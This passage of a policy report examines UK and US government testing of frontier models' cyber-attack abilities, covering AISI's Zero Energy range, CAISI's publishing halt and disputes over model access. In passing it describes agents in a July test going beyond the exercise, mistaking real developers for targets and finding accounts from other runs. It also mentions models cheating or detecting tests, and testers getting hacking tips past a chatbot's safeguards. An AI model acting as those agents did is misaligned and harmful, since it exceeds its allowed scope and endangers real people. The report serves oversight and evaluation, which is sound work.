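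The government had given advice alongside its measurements before. In April it sent business leaders an open letter about AI cyber threats that directed them to the NCSC's guidance and free Early Warning service (WiredGov, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*). AISI and the NCSC had also written together about how defenders could use AI to strengthen systems, investigate threats and automate parts of their response.

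The NCSC and AISI's parent ministry jointly run the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which covers the government's own systems. The government case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the centre is exploring using frontier models in defence, and includes AISI's evaluations as part of the background.

This division of work lets AISI report a result without having to tell every company what to do about it. But the NCSC helped review the range and then interpreted the result, so both bodies' public statements rest on a single test. An attack on the same network by an outside team, or a test on a second range built by other people, would provide more independent evidence.

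Neither body controls how politicians use the findings. The day before AISI published its results, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI moves towards systems that could build themselves. ITPro reported that he drew on AISI's research, including its estimates of how fast the time horizon for cyber tasks was growing. Those estimates concern hacking exercises and are at most indirect evidence about AI that could build itself.

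### What AISI's support for the "Critical" rating confirms

OpenAI rates the dangers of its models under its own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. It had already rated both Astra models "Critical" for cyber-attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level lower. AISI said its results supported the "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

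Zero Energy is relevant to whether models can devise new strategies, because AISI gave the models only a goal and they worked out how to reach it. Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) similarly reports that AISI took the result as evidence that the models can develop and carry out new attacks on protected targets by themselves.

The evidence is weaker for the rest of that definition. The router mistake let the models skip the break-in, so the attack did not clearly run from start to finish. AISI had turned off some protections, so the network was less hardened than its designers had intended, and it was only one target. In September, Irregular had found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. That finding and AISI's can both be correct, because Zero Energy was not fully hardened and Irregular used different tasks.

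AISI's result does not confirm that either model can find zero-day flaws in many real critical systems. Zero Energy simulated only one company, so even finding an unknown flaw there would not show this. OpenAI's rating does not require that ability, because either of the two abilities is enough. But a reader who sees "Critical" in a headline could easily assume AISI had tested the models on something like a power grid.

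AISI checked OpenAI's rating independently, by designing its own test instead of reviewing OpenAI's. But OpenAI set the threshold, and another company could set a different one. A developer may have a commercial reason to rate a model too low, so that it can sell the model with fewer restrictions, or too high, as critics suspected Anthropic of doing with Mythos. AISI's support for the "Critical" rating makes it harder to dismiss as marketing. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure also fits its lower rating. AISI plans to test other developers' models, and the check will be more demanding if one of them solves Zero Energy after its developer has rated it below "Critical".

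AISI's support also came late for customers, as it published its findings about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra launched and about three months after GPT-6 Astra did. AISI tested both models with their safeguards off, so it confirmed how dangerous they could be without them but did not test whether OpenAI's protections were strong enough for a public release.

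## The US testing centre and the limits on publishing results

AISI published its Zero Energy results, including the faults in its own range, less than three weeks after it tested GPT-6.2 Astra. By then its American counterpart, CAISI, had almost stopped publishing its assessments. In June 2026, officials reportedly told it to stop, just after the president gave the security agencies the lead in cyber testing.

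### CAISI's work up to May 2026

CAISI tests models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. It focuses on national security risks from cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in 2024, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute.

The institute nearly lost much of its staff soon after President Trump returned to office. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on planned job cuts that critics said would severely damage the government's ability to study AI risks. Most of the institute's employees were still on probation, which made them easy to dismiss. The institute escaped the cuts because it had support in Congress and the technology industry and its staff had technical skills, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid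 DOGE scrutiny* (2025). Elon Musk's company xAI signed an agreement with the institute even as Musk's cost-cutting team threatened its future.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. In a statement quoted in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He wanted CAISI to help American companies innovate and to check that their systems were secure.

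CAISI kept testing models and published some of its findings. In September 2025 it reported security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and on 1 May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. By 5 May it was also expanding its work with American developers. It had made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

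CAISI did this with very little money. It receives $10 million a year from Congress. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting a $10 million loan spread over two years. Even so, Transformer described CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

CAISI also kept losing its leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Some officials blamed his removal on the administration's feud with Anthropic. Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using the company's technology, after a dispute with the Defense Department over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned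 in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became acting head of CAISI, according to Democratic congressman Khanna's (2026) letter to Lutnick.

### The June executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), divides the work as follows.

| Task | Who is responsible | Timing | Secrecy |
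|---|---|---|---|
| Develop a way to measure models' cyber abilities | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Within 60 days of the order | Classified; agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Decide how capable a "covered frontier model" must be | The director of the NSA, after consulting others | Within the same 60 days | Part of the classified process |
| Give the government access to covered models | Developers, if they choose | For up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | Confidentiality, security and nondisclosure terms |
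| Choose trusted partners for early access | Developers and the government together | Before general release | No terms stated |
| Find software flaws and coordinate repairs | A clearinghouse led by the Treasury, with the NSA and CISA | Set up within 30 days | No terms stated |

Under the order, the government's access comes up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", though press reports often described the 30 days as a period before public release. If the rule had applied to Mythos Preview, the government could have had the model up to 30 days before the companies in Project Glasswing did.

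Developers do not have to take part. The order explicitly rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models. Herald Business' *White House finalizes AI security testing framework* reported that companies would be "required" to hand over models, which can only mean companies that have joined the scheme.

The order does not mention CAISI. It gives the Commerce Department a consultative role through the director of NIST, but does not specify which agency's staff will run the tests. It neither bans nor requires publishing the results.

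One sentence gives the NSA's director the power to make "such a determination". The phrase most naturally refers to the threshold for a covered model, but Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, took it to cover sharing assessments too. If he is right, the head of an intelligence agency decides which researchers may see the results.

### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed sources, who said the White House had also made CAISI take down its May announcement about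 Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI was still evaluating models internally.

Formally, Cairncross has only a consultative role in the new testing process. But the Journal reported that the order was a win for him and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who both wanted security to count for more in evaluations. Some officials saw the halt as Cairncross's attempt to gain more control. They were also annoyed that the order seemed to create a new group to do what CAISI already did. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power.

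On 12 June the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Transformer, CAISI appears to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but its findings seem to have had little effect on the decision. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon contacted Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, with concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models.

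### How the Kimi K3 assessment came out

On 23 July, six weeks after the reported instruction, NIST published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 by CAISI and AISI, which found the Chinese model well behind the best American ones. The government had not yet finished the testing framework, so the halt should still have been in force. Officials do not appear to have said who approved the exception.

There are several likely reasons. Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights, so there was less commercial information to protect, and one of the two tests was already public. AISI could also have published the British half of the work alone. The administration may have been happy to publicise a finding that American models were ahead. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, it had told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", though that instruction concerned propaganda and censorship,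 not hacking.

Even CAISI's work on Chinese models became more restricted. Khanna cited reports that its recent evaluations had left out propaganda and censorship, the subject the plan had assigned to it. In August he asked Lutnick why officials had blocked its assessments. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

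Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through other organisations. In the autumn, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry test developed with the centre, along with results for about 30 models. FedScoop reported that the models were right about half the time on questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Officials have evidently not stopped every release connected with the centre, but a company published these results, and chemistry questions raise few of the problems that a working cyber-attack does.

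### Who tests models now

The White House finished its voluntary testing framework by the order's 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). An official also declined to tell reporters how the government would report results. On 4 August the administration discussed the framework privately with leading developers. Later that month the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, DiMolfetta reported.

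The framework was still secret in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who could read it. The division of testing between CAISI and the NSA is therefore unclear. The NSA's director sets the threshold for covered models, but CAISI has established relationships with developers and experience testing their models.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaves more of the checking to the companies themselves. The companies promised internal controls against hacking and other dangers, a team to make sure the controls work, outside audits and board oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and the administration has not said how it will check that companies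 comply. Developers can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using those evaluators. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn told the Associated Press that this leaves government testers with an unclear mission.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The force coordinates policy across the government and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would put the deadline in early February 2027. It has told companies that reporting and fixing incidents is a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no description of how it would enforce this.

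CAISI, now called CAISSI, remains in the Commerce Department and has no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

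In the summer the House science committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's functions into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. Another draft bill would have authorised $100 million, but negotiations over it stalled. More money and a legal mandate would make CAISI harder to sideline, but would not oblige developers to act on its findings.

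### Why cyber results are hard to publish

Suppose an evaluation unit finds that an unreleased model can take over a simulated company network, partly by exploiting an unknown flaw in a widely used program. A full report would describe the task, the model, the steps it took and the flaw, and explain why the government considers the result dangerous. There is a reason to withhold each of these, though some reasons are much stronger than others.

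Publishing a task can ruin it as a test, because later models may learn the answers in training. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so his company kept DualChem's data out of circulation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation platform, announced in July, also grades models on exclusive data. A good cyber range is expensive to replace, so a unit may need to keep its tasks secret for as long as it uses them.

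A record of the model's steps would give attackers a worked example, showing which instructions and tools had succeeded and where the model had gone wrong. The scaffold is also sensitive, because a good one can considerably improve a model's results. A score alone is much less useful to attackers. It may help a criminal choose which model to try, but a capable criminal can find that out by experimenting.

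If the model has found a real flaw, publishing it would put the program's users at risk until its maker releases a fix and they install it. The clearinghouse in the June order is meant to speed this up by checking reported flaws and deciding which fixes are most urgent. The risk to users is a very strong reason for secrecy, but usually only until most of them have installed the fix.

Developers also want secrecy, because an unreleased model may reveal what a company plans to sell and a version without safeguards is dangerous if malicious users obtain it. They therefore insist on contracts that restrict what testers can disclose. When testing is voluntary, a developer may withhold its next model from a unit that published more than the developer liked. This gives developers some power over whether unwelcome findings are published, even findings that contain no real secrets.

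The government's reasons for calling a result dangerous may depend on classified intelligence. To decide which abilities matter most, officials need to know what hostile groups can already do and which important systems are weak. Publishing the threshold for a dangerous result might reveal some of this, and might also encourage a developer to design a model that falls just below it. The NSA may also have a more self-interested reason for secrecy, since it breaks into foreign systems and might want to use a technique that a model has discovered.

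These reasons justify withholding parts of a report, but not all of it. Publishing the number of attempts, the number of successes and the main limitations of the test would reveal very little about how to attack anyone. The contractual argument hardly applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Both of the CAISI reports that Budd cited as useful public work were about DeepSeek's open-weight models.

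### The case for publishing

The June order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should get better defensive tools, but few of them are likely to have staff cleared to read a classified assessment. Their managers can learn of a danger from a public result, which also gives them a reason to spend money on defence now. When AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC could cite them as it told British organisations to reconsider their risk plans. CISA could issue the same advice without a public test, but managers at a busy hospital would find it easier to put off.

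Outsiders also cannot correct a result they never see. Readers could allow for the router mistake in Zero Energy because AISI disclosed it. In a secret test, a similar mistake might lead officials to overestimate a model's abilities without anyone outside noticing. A unit could also underestimate them by using too small a token budget or a poor scaffold. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI agents, told the Associated Press that checking only an agent's final answer can miss a huge mistake along the way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that the public should not have to accept claims about AI on "institutional faith".

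The security agencies' own reviewers can help catch technical mistakes, and cleared staff may know more about real attacks than academics do. Internal review offers less protection against political pressure, because the reviewers work for the same administration as the officials who want a particular answer. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objected to decisions of such public consequence being made without public explanation.

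Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the government's actions. Without published test results, Anthropic's customers could not tell whether the June export controls were a proportionate response to what the models could do. In an August letter released by Senator Warner's office (2026), a group of senators asked for a clear public framework. They warned against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions", which could make Chinese models look cheaper and more predictable. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers had also attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

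When the US government doesn't publish its test results, the public has no official US findings to compare with developers' claims about their own models. AISI published its own results for Mythos Preview within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement, and later backed OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the two Astra models. CAISI published nothing comparable about these American models, so Americans had to rely largely on a foreign government for independent public assessments. Even that source is uncertain, because the administration may want developers to keep their newest models from the UK.

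Members of both parties support publication. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent on 26 June to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Senator Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise and said he wanted it to work with CAISI. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Khanna, a Democrat, also wanted the assessments brought back.

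A testing unit has strong reason to publish overall results and test conditions, which help defenders and let outsiders question the government's conclusions. There is little reason to publish working attack methods, because the few outsiders who could check them properly can get them privately, and a public release would also reach criminals.

### Between secrecy and full publication

A unit can publish a summary and keep its tasks private. The institutes did this for Kimi K3, publishing scores on two tests and a short conclusion. This was enough to warn defenders, although they did not name the American models in the comparison. A summary is most useful when it names the models and gives the number of attempts, the token budget and any known faults in the test. AISI published these details for two closed OpenAI models in December, so agreements with developers need not prevent it.

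A unit can publish some secrets later, once they have lost their value. ExploitBench, for example, used only software flaws that Chrome's developers had already repaired. Delay works well for such flaws because the repair is a clear point after which publication becomes much safer.

It works less well for warnings about a model's abilities. AISI published its results for GPT-6 Astra about three months after the model's release. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, a three-month wait uses up 43% to 75% of the time defenders have to prepare. A unit could avoid this by publishing its overall finding at once and the technical details later.

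A confidential annex would put the sensitive details in a separate document for the people who need them, such as the developer, the cyber authority and the operators of important systems. The system cards that developers publish with new models already work in a similar way. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities that AISI found, and AISI presumably gave the companies more detail than they published. Neither card lists any that CAISI found. The weakness of this arrangement is that the developer writes the public account of tests on its own product.

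The June order provides the confidential part of such a system by allowing agencies to share classified assessments with developers and selected researchers, but it does not require a public part. CAISI could publish a short summary of each assessment, giving the model's name, its success rate and the test conditions, while the NSA kept its threshold and intelligence classified. Officials would still decide what went into the summary, so Congress might also need to see the confidential annex to check that they had not left out an embarrassing result.

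## The UK institute's staff, money and access to models

A testing unit needs skilled staff, money for cyber ranges and computing, and models to test. AISI has about eight times CAISI's annual budget but no legal right to access models. In September 2026, its early access to new American models stopped after the White House asked developers to let US agencies test them first.

### What a testing unit consists of

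Running tests like the British ones takes many kinds of work. Engineers design the simulated networks, which took five months for Zero Energy, and build the scaffolds that let models act on them. Security experts write the tasks, time people on them and read the records of a model's attempts to see how it succeeded or why it failed. Someone has to work out how many runs a result needs. Since the July incident, AISI has also needed people to respond when its monitoring catches an agent going beyond a test. Other staff negotiate access with developers and pass findings to the security agencies.

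One person may do several of these jobs, but a unit needs both AI engineers and security specialists. A security specialist might conclude that a model can't do a task when it would have succeeded with a better scaffold. An AI engineer might not notice a badly configured router, a mistake that even AISI's own review of Zero Energy missed.

A unit can get some of this expertise from contractors. SpecterOps helped AISI build its ranges, and Irregular worked with AISI on the effect of larger token budgets. The unit's own staff must still be skilled enough to check a contractor's work, and contractors who handle secret tasks or unreleased models need the same security precautions as employees.

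### AISI's people and budget

AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, who came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Star. Only some of them test AI models' cyber-attack abilities, because AISI also studies chemical and biological weapons and the manipulation of human behaviour. The reported totals do not show how many staff do cyber testing, or how much AISI spends on computing and contractors.

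The same article put the government's backing for AISI at £360 million, without giving a period. A later Associated Press report, carried by WSOC-TV as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (30 November), put CAISI's funding at about $10 million a year and said this was one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. AISI's budget is therefore about $80 million a year, or £60 million at the exchange rate in the Times article. The £360 million equals six years of that budget, so it must be a multi-year total.

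In October the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported that the money is for testing and research. The sum is about twice AISI's current annual budget, so spreading it over three years would raise annual spending by about two-thirds. The government also cites a figure of £500 million, which covers AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing.

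AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year. Many of them gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there. If all 100 employees earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the estimated annual budget. Pensions, taxes and senior pay would add to this, but most of the budget probably goes on other things, such as computing, contractors and research grants. Limits on public-sector pay may therefore hold back recruitment more than a shortage of money does.

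Some employees call the work a government "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to stay long. Turnover hurts a testing unit because the people who built a range know its weaknesses best. AISI's leadership has changed too. Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May. Henry de Zoete was director by September, and *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) shows that he shared the role with Nate Burnikell in November.

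Hiring from the companies that AISI tests can also create conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Employees who hope to return to a developer have a reason not to annoy it, even if they have sold their shares.

### How CAISI and the AI Office compare

CAISI's $10 million a year would pay about 50 people at AISI's highest ordinary salary, with nothing left for computers or ranges. A loan raised CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million, still less than a fifth of AISI's budget. CAISI's budget is only part of the US government's resources for testing, because the NSA also takes part and has its own staff and equipment.

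Published staff numbers for the EU's AI Office range from 36 to more than 140. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports the higher figure, which Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave in answer to a member of the European Parliament. It adds that the staff included over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* gives the lower figure, citing the outlet's earlier reporting that the office began enforcement with a team of 36.

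These figures can all be correct because they count different groups. The safety unit is one part of the office. The enforcement team probably overlaps with the safety unit, since both deal with the most capable models, so adding 36 to 40 would count some people twice. The figure of 36 is less certain because it does not come from an official count.

The AI Office's safety unit, with about 40 people, is the closest match to AISI's 100. The comparison slightly overstates the office's capacity for testing, because its staff also have to check whether developers obey the law, which AISI does not do. The figures don't show how many people in Brussels could run a test like Zero Energy.

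### What each kind of access allows

A developer can give a testing unit anything from an ordinary customer account to an unfinished model with its safeguards off.

| Access | What a tester can find out | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | What a customer can do with it, and how hard the safeguards are to get around | What the model could do without safeguards |
| Finished product before release | The same, while the developer can still fix problems | What the model could do without safeguards |
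| Version with safeguards off | What the model itself is able to do | Whether members of the public could use that ability |
| Early checkpoint | How an ability is developing, perhaps weeks before launch | What the final version will do |
| Visible reasoning | Why an attempt failed, and whether the model cheated or suspected a test | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
| Large token budget and enough time | Whether the model can keep up a long attack, and how reliably | What a still larger budget would allow |

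A testing unit needs both access to a model without safeguards and enough money for a large token budget. Short attempts on a small budget can miss much of what a model can do, even without safeguards, and a large budget is wasted if the model refuses to start the task.

Tests with the safeguards on measure how much effort an attacker would need to get around them, which tests with the safeguards off cannot do. In the spring of 2026, AISI's specialists took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI shares such findings with the companies so that they can strengthen their systems.

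For tests of a model without its safeguards, developers can supply a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. AISI had such versions when it studied the biological safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The developer may also have to switch off separate filters such as cyber classifiers.

An early checkpoint gives a unit more time to test, but the developer may keep training the model afterwards, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Ideally, a unit gets an early version to prepare its tests and the final version to check the results.

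A model's written reasoning can change how a unit interprets its score. The reasoning might show that the model failed because a file was missing from the test computer, or that it passed by finding a shortcut. After the July incident, AISI used the agents' reasoning to work out why they had mistaken real developers for targets. Model developers may be reluctant to share the full reasoning, because a competitor could use it to train a rival model.

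AISI's researchers are not told how the leading models are trained, so they cannot check whether a model was trained on exercises very similar to AISI's, or whether its developer removed some dangerous material that a user could later put back through further training. Keeping test tasks private reduces the first problem. Investigating the second requires retraining the model, and AISI can retrain a closed model only if the developer agrees.

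### Twelve runs in four days

The November test of GPT-6.2 Astra gives an idea of what such access costs. AISI tested the model on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November and completed 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours. One after another, 12 runs of that length would take

12 × 15.4 hours = 184.8 hours,

which is almost eight days. The four dates contain only 96 hours, so the runs must have overlapped.

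Two copies of the network would barely have been enough. Six runs of median length on each would take 92.4 hours, leaving less than four hours for resetting the machines or for longer runs. With four copies, the same work would take about 46 hours. AISI would also have to keep the copies separate, because in July agents in different runs found each other's accounts, and the developer would have to let several copies of the model run at once.

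Testing a slower model in the same number of days takes more equipment. GPT-6 Astra's median time was 42.6 hours, so 12 runs of that length would take three weeks one after another. To finish them in four days, AISI would need at least six copies of the network, because each copy could fit only two runs into that time. If a developer offers only a few days before launch, whether a unit gets a result may depend on how many networks it can run at once.

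Running the model cost much less than paying staff to build the range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run was $168 at OpenAI's public prices, so 12 runs cost roughly $2,000. Five months' pay for one specialist on AISI's maximum salary of £145,000 is about £60,000 ($80,000), or 40 times as much, and more than one person worked on building Zero Energy. The same range can be used for many tests, which spreads the expense, but only until models solve it too easily.

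The balance may shift as tests get longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, which works out at about $2.30 per million. At that price, a run of a billion tokens would cost $2,300, and 12 such runs nearly $28,000. AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

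Developers could cover these costs by giving a unit free use of their models. In October OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million of model credits for a separate British laboratory on biological threats. A testing unit should be more cautious than the laboratory about accepting credits, because a developer can limit how thoroughly the unit tests its model by restricting them.

### How AISI lost and regained early access

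AISI's access to models has always depended on developers' promises. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to submit new models to the institute. By May 2024, the House of Commons science committee wanted the government to name any developer that had not submitted its models before release, according to Wired-Gov. Under this arrangement, AISI has still tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the 2025 to 2026 annual report of its parent ministry, DSIT.

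AISI had very good access to models in the first half of 2026. In April, it was the only government organisation outside the US to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

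Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that AISI had never before missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and that similar American bodies had received Mythos 5.1. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would be able to review frontier models in future.

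Members of Parliament were already unhappy with AISI for another reason. On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained to de Zoete that the institute had left a July meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when members would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, wrote that public institutions should not work with Parliament in this way.

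De Zoete also wrote to Byrne that month about AISI's lack of access to Mythos 5.1. He said Anthropic had not singled out AISI, because it had given the model to no organisation outside the US. He noted that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and, in a passage quoted by Mint, said that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represented jumps in ability across the industry. His points were fair, but his letter also confirmed that AISI could test only the models developers chose to provide.

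On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI launched several more models. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head was reportedly among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing.

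A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted American systems to be secure before foreign partners saw the models. The official added that the developers were American and that the US applied the same policy to every frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This is partly reasonable, because if a model can find flaws in American systems, the US government will want to repair them before more people have the model. But it does not explain why agencies in both countries could not test the model at the same time, as they had done before.

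The request may not have caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes it as an order that led to the restriction, while other reports call it a request. Politico's report appeared more than three weeks after the model's launch, though officials may have asked much earlier. Anthropic had said at launch that the model was available only to US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access.

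The policy also cannot have excluded AISI completely, because AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. AISI can still test a model before launch if US agencies finish their review early enough, but if the developer launches as soon as that review ends, AISI gets the model no earlier than the first customers.

The White House changed its position in October. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that AISI could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for it privately. The next day Narayan said that testing had resumed and included Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In November AISI received GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

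Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two press reports. Counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, it lasted 40 days, which is a substantial part of the time defenders have before open-weight models catch up.

The effect on cyber testing was probably smaller than either number suggests, because AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber tests until 1 October. The political effect was larger. Two days before Politico's report, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had met President Trump in New York, on a trip where he promoted AISI as a leader in international AI safety.

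### British plans for a legal right to test

Successive ministers have preferred to regulate AI where people use it, so a medical regulator would deal with AI in hospitals and a financial regulator with AI in banks. Feryal Clark, then a minister, stated this policy in July 2025 when asked whether the government would give AISI statutory powers, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Narayan repeated it in April 2026 when asked about compulsory safety assessments for AI with dangerous offensive abilities, and said AISI's role was to build up evidence about the risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

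Regulating AI sector by sector works poorly for cyber-attacks. A model that can break into company networks is dangerous before any hospital or bank buys it, and sector regulators don't supervise the attackers who use it.

Parliamentary pressure grew in the autumn. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, covers testing by regulators before products reach the market in its chapter on problems with existing protections. In October Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, questioned four developers about how they work with AISI and then questioned AISI, according to the committee's announcement *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

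The committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. It lists the lack of statutory powers to access models as one of ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The bill would require developers of high-risk systems to back up their safety claims and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A significant change in a model's abilities or safeguards would trigger a new assessment.

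Under the committee's proposal, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator, rather than AISI, would have the power to delay a model's release or suspend a service. AISI could then keep a cooperative relationship with developers while the regulator made demands of them. Developers might still become less open with AISI if they knew its findings could lead to a ban.

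The government has not adopted the plan. On 30 November Burnham said independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, but he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The government does intend to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services, data centres and IT providers and would require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers have promised amendments on AI incidents but have not announced any that would give AISI a right to test models.

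### Voluntary access or a legal right

Companies have voluntarily given AISI far more access than a customer gets, including unreleased checkpoints, versions without safeguards and enough use of the models for long tests. Voluntary access can also begin quickly, without a dispute over what a statute means. A company that complied only because it had to might provide the legal minimum and no technical help. A law would have to specify the version of the model, the state of its safeguards, the token budget and the time allowed, because a company could satisfy a simple guarantee of "access" with the public product and a small token budget.

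Because access is voluntary, AISI can lose it for reasons unrelated to its work and has an incentive to avoid offending developers. A company can also refuse to cooperate and escape scrutiny without penalty. Naming such companies, as the science committee proposed in 2024, would be an easy first step. It would have achieved little in September, when it was common knowledge that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 and the US government supported keeping new models from it.

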